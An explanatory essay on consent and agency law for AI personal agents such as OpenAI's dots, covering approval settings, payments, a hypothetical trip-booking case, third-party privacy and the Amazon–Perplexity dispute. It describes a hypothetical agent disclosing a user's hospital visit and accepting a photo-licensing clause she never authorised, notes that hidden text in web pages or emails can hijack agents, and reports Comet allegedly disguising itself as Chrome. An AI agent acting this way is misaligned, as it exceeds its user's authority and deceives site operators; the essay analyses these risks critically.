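A personal agent is an AI system that acts for a user through accounts she has connected. Sora users could look at a video of themselves and delete it from the app, but some of an agent's actions, such as emailing the user's manager or buying a flight, are harder to reverse. The user gives much of her permission when she connects the accounts, before she knows what the agent will do with them.

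OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. It opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as a move against Meta's rival agent, Muse.

### What users approve once and what they approve each time

A ChatGPT dot works between conversations and has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) summarises OpenAI's rules for signing in and paying. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the choices for connected apps such as email. Together they require the following.

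| Action | When the user approves it |
|---|---|
| Connecting an email account | Once |
| Signing in to a website with a saved login | Once, until the session expires or she clears the cookies |
| Opening a website the dot has not used before | Each time, if she keeps the setting "Always ask" |
| Sending an email or an invitation | Each time or not at all, depending on her settings |
| Paying or booking | Each time |
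| Changing a password or transferring money | She has to do it herself |

A user can set ChatGPT to ask before every action in a connected app, only before it makes changes, or only before riskier actions. Some individual accounts also offer "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message, sharing health information and making a purchase. Tightening a setting does not disconnect the app, which the user has to do separately.

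The technical permission an agent receives is often broader than its task requires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) found that the permission OpenAI requests for Gmail and Google Calendar goes well beyond reading. That permission determines what the software can do, but a user who grants it has not necessarily agreed to everything it allows.

Payments have the strictest check. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for US customers in November, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI plans to relax this by letting users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or time.

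The user pays for most mistakes. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who scanned her face to approve a flight on the wrong day authorised the payment, so the $50 cap does not protect her. She could try to recover the money from OpenAI, but its terms limit its liability. Where the law allows that limit, a Plus subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year could get no more than $240.

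### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The law already has rules for people, called agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals. The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes three ways in which an agent's act can bind the principal.

An agent has **actual authority** if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take the action. Her authority also covers steps that are needed for the task or normally go with it. An assistant told to book a hotel may give the hotel her employer's name without asking.

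**Apparent authority** protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. If an employer tells a hotel that his assistant handles his travel, and privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $200 a night, the hotel can hold the employer to a $250 booking.

Under **ratification**, a principal who learns of an unauthorised act and accepts it, for example by staying in a hotel the agent booked, is bound as if he had authorised it from the start. He must know the material facts, and he cannot accept only part of the transaction. Silence can count as acceptance if a reasonable person would have objected.

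Agency law fits an AI agent imperfectly, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. This can leave the user worse off than someone who employs a human assistant. An assistant who exceeds her instructions when booking a hotel may fail to bind her employer, and may have to compensate the hotel herself. Software has no money and cannot be sued. If a court treats it as a tool, its mistakes may count as the user's own, much as if the user had typed the wrong date.

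Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. OpenAI designs the dot, can change it overnight, and has commercial interests, so its customers cannot assume that it owes them the loyalty a human assistant would. A good assistant also doesn't take orders from strangers, but hidden text in a web page or email can make an AI agent do something its user never requested. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI acknowledges its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. It is hard to say that a user consented to an action caused by a stranger's hidden text, though she did choose to use a system that she may have known was vulnerable.

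Courts could still borrow the test for actual authority by asking what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. They would then not have to decide whether software has beliefs, and companies would have a standard to design for.

### Arranging a trip

Suppose Ruth has connected her email to an agent and writes: "Sort out my trip to the Denver conference in May. Keep the flight under $600." The agent searches her inbox for the dates. It emails her colleague Tom to ask whether he can take her Friday meeting, and explains that she cannot travel earlier because of a hospital appointment. It then accepts a booking website's terms and pays $580 for a ticket she cannot change. The table breaks each step into its parts.

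| Step | Does Ruth's request cover it? |
|---|---|
| Finding the conference dates in her inbox | Yes |
| Keeping unrelated details from her sister's emails | No |
| Asking Tom to take the meeting | Probably |
| Telling Tom about the hospital | No |
| Accepting the website's ordinary booking terms | Probably |
| Accepting a clause that lets the website use her photograph in advertisements | No |
| Paying $580 | Only if she approves the purchase |

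The agent has to search some irrelevant messages to find the dates, and Ruth has little reason to object to that, but remembering those messages is a different matter. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says that eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalise the service if a user has turned on ChatGPT's memory. Users currently cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories, so Ruth would have trouble finding out what it had kept about her sister.

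An assistant would normally send Ruth's request to Tom, although a cautious one might check with her first. But very few people would want an assistant to tell a colleague that the reason for a request is a hospital visit. Ruth chose the setting that allows the agent to send email because she wanted to save herself trouble with routine messages, so it is poor evidence that she wanted to tell Tom about her health. The LinkedIn case depended on a similar distinction, since members had agreed to one invitation but plausibly not to the reminders.

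Apparent authority matters here because Tom will assume that Ruth wrote an email sent from her address, and he should be able to rely on that if he agrees to take the meeting. The email can bind her to the arrangement without showing that she consented to every sentence in it. OpenAI's Dots agents will soon get their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). If the email came from such an address, Tom would at least know that he might want to check with Ruth.

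Ruth's $600 limit is not enough to establish that she consented to the payment, because she might have paid $650 for a ticket she could change. If the approval screen showed only the flight and the total, she approved the price without being told that the ticket was non-refundable, which would probably have mattered to her. The screen should say so. Spending limits agreed in advance would make this problem worse, because they cap how much she can lose but don't ensure that she gets what she wanted.

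### Whether the agent's click binds Ruth

American law recognized automated contracting long before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Federal law also requires the electronic agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Courts have also held people to terms that someone else accepted for them. In *Hofer v. The Gap* (2007), a federal court in Massachusetts applied Expedia's terms to an injured traveller whose friend had made the booking.

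Ruth told her agent to arrange the trip, so a court would probably hold that she has a contract with the booking website. Letting customers keep the tickets they liked and disown the others by blaming their software would be unfair to the website. Companies can't blame their software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

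The clause about her photograph is less clearly binding. On Llewellyn's account, Ruth would have given blanket assent only to reasonable booking terms if she had clicked the button herself, and she can hardly have authorised software to agree to more than that. The website's operator would answer that she ratified the contract by taking the flight. But she did not know about the clause, and ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts.

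The agent's activity log could weaken this reply. A dot's user can open a log of each step it took, and a website's operator might argue that Ruth could have found the clause there and objected. Ms. Hughes was bound to Photobucket's terms on similar reasoning, because she could have checked its website. But people use agents to avoid following every step, so a user who hasn't read the log should not be treated as having approved what is in it.

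Mistakes are harder to resolve when no human made the decision. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading software exchanged cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate after a fault on the platform. Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to undo the trades on the ground of mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, because the program only did what he had set it to do. That approach works poorly for an agent built on a language model, since nobody at OpenAI decided how it would respond to a particular airline's website. Ruth's instruction is better evidence of intent, and an airline that sees an obviously absurd booking should not be able to exploit it.

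### The people in the inbox

Ruth's sister did not agree to have an AI system read her emails. Privacy International raised this problem about an earlier OpenAI agent in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asking what happens to the data of a user's family and employer.

People who send an email accept that the recipient may show it to others. Ruth could ask a human assistant to go through her inbox, and her sister would have little reason to complain if he looked only for conference dates. An agent that does the same and keeps nothing seems no worse, except that it sends what it reads to a company with hundreds of millions of customers, which a human assistant would not normally do. Ruth's sister may have chosen not to use ChatGPT for that reason.

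Google scanned emails to target advertisements, including emails that people without Gmail accounts sent to Gmail users. Some of these senders sued, and Google argued that they had impliedly consented by emailing its users. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh, who also ruled in the LinkedIn and Facebook cases, refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning that accepting Google's argument would largely defeat the law against intercepting messages. The next year she declined to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because each person's knowledge of the scanning might differ.

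An agent that opens a delivered message at the recipient's request is in a better legal position than Google was, because it may not be intercepting anything. But the moral point still applies to further uses of the message. Ruth can share her sister's email to get help with a trip, but she has no authority to donate it for training. Xcelcor reports that on personal plans, ChatGPT's training setting also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps, so Ruth's choice affects people who will never see the setting. A company could protect them by excluding the contents of other people's messages from training, whatever the user chooses, and by deleting what the agent read after the task is finished.

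### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

Ruth at least chose to have an agent write for her, whereas Grammarly, a company that sells writing software, used people's names without asking them. Its "Expert Review" feature gave users AI-generated comments on their drafts, presented as inspired by particular writers and scholars, living and dead. Journalists found their own names in it in March 2026. Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, first offered to let people opt out by email, then switched the feature off within days. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action over the commercial use of people's names without consent.

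Superhuman's best argument was that the feature drew on published work and told users that the experts were not affiliated with it. A teacher may tell a class what George Orwell would have disliked about their essays without his estate's permission, but the teacher is plainly giving her own opinion. A paid product that puts a new comment beside a living editor's name uses the editor's reputation to support advice she might think is bad, when she sells that kind of advice for a living.

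The opt-out was little help because experts had to discover they were in the product before they could leave it. The comments generated in Angwin's name also differ from the email Ruth's agent wrote. Ruth gave an instruction that the email can be compared with, and she may later ratify the email, whereas Angwin gave no instruction. The company could have avoided the problem by dropping the names and offering the same advice as its own.

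### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

A user's permission may not be enough if a website's owner objects to the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its automated visits as ordinary use of Google's Chrome browser, and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity answered that an assistant working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers its advertisements.

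On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation, which probably broke federal and Californian computer access laws. The Ninth Circuit temporarily paused her order the following week. Neither step decided the case, since a preliminary injunction rests on a judge's view of who is likely to win.

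Chesney had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit considered a company that had people's permission to collect their data from Facebook and kept doing so after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The judges compared this to someone who has a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box at a bank. If the bank orders him off the premises because he arrived with a shotgun, the friend's permission does not let him back in.

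The bank comparison supports Amazon on the narrow point that Ruth's consent removes only her own complaint about what the agent does in her account. Amazon may have a separate complaint about the use of its computers. An agent that hides that it is an agent also makes fraud harder for Amazon to detect. But the bank example is persuasive largely because the messenger carries a shotgun. A bank would look less reasonable if it turned away every polite messenger while charging for its own messenger service. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so competition law may be a better way to decide whether it can exclude others.

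Other companies are also restricting agents. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's Muse, and that in November United Airlines announced limits on agents that reach its systems directly or through travel agencies. If Ruth's flight to Denver is on United, her agent may breach the airline's policy by doing what she told it to. She could lose the booking or her account as a result, and the company that sold her the agent should warn her of that risk.

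### Whether AI could read the terms for her

Agents might also fix the problem of unread contracts, since software can read 12,000 words in seconds. If a fifth of shoppers used agents that declined to buy on bad terms, sellers would face the informed minority that Bakos and colleagues looked for but did not find.

Early tests had mixed results. In *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (2022), the law professor Noam Kolt put questions about websites' terms of service to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It picked up subtle cues but did poorly on some questions about clauses that favoured consumers, and its answers depended heavily on how he worded the question. GPT-3's errors are no longer a good guide to the accuracy of current models, which read much better. The finding about wording still matters because Ruth does not know which questions to ask.

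An agent can understand a page and still act badly on it. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested web agents on tasks that contained dark patterns, such as an extra product already in the basket. The designs steered the agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Newer agents may resist better, but companies can redesign their pages to influence those agents too.

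The informed-minority argument also assumes that sellers cannot tell who has read the terms. If agents identified themselves, as Amazon wants them to, sellers could offer good terms only to customers whose agents read them. For the argument to hold, agents would also have to refuse bad terms, and an agent told to find the cheapest flight will probably accept any terms.

Having an AI agent read the terms could even weaken Ruth's legal position. Austin Skaggs avoided being bound by xAI's terms because the notice was in small grey type at the bottom of a black page, but an agent would read that notice as easily as any other text. Since agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what her agent learned on the job, a company could argue that Ruth had notice of every clause her software processed. Courts should be slow to accept this argument, because what the agent learns helps Ruth only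 if it tells her.

The more promising use is for the agent to apply limits that Ruth has set. She could tell it never to accept a licence to her face or voice, and to check with her if no service meets that condition. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Custom Rules, which already let users give a dot preferences. With such a rule, Ruth would make a real decision about what matters to her without having to understand each contract. However, she would need an agent from a company with no stake in whether she accepts the terms, so it would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's software alone to find the flaws in OpenAI's terms.

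### How often an agent should ask

Asking Ruth before every action would solve most of these problems only if she read each request, and people seldom keep doing that for long. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed a phone app. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but it shows how rarely they have reason to refuse.

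Frequent permission requests make approval a habit. Suppose Ruth's agent asks her 30 times a day and one request in 500 would seriously harm her if approved. She would see a harmful request about every 17 days, after approving about 500 harmless ones. By then she would probably press "Allow" as quickly as she once pressed "Join". The company would also have a record that she approved the harmful action, which it could use against her.

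Well-timed requests can reduce the burden of giving consent. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) described setting up a dot that began with little access and asked for more as tasks required it. He found the requests natural and not annoying. However, he had used the dot for only a few days, and users are most attentive when a product is new to them.

An agent would probably protect Ruth better by asking for her consent less often, and about more important things, than by asking constantly. It could search for flights and draft messages without asking, if she can undo the result. It should stop before it spends money, discloses something private, or accepts an unusual term, and tell her in one sentence what is at stake. *Delegation Rights* sets roughly the same limits. OpenAI's rules are similar for payments, but if a user chooses "Always allow" for email, the agent may be able to disclose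 private information without asking her first.

Ruth's agent would then have interrupted her twice about Denver, to ask whether to mention the hospital to Tom and whether she wanted a $580 ticket that she could not change. If the booking website had wanted her photograph, the agent would have asked her about that too. A company that designs its agent this way has to decide which actions are serious, and it will sometimes get that wrong. It should therefore pay for the losses when its agent skips a question it should have asked, because Ruth had no chance to refuse.
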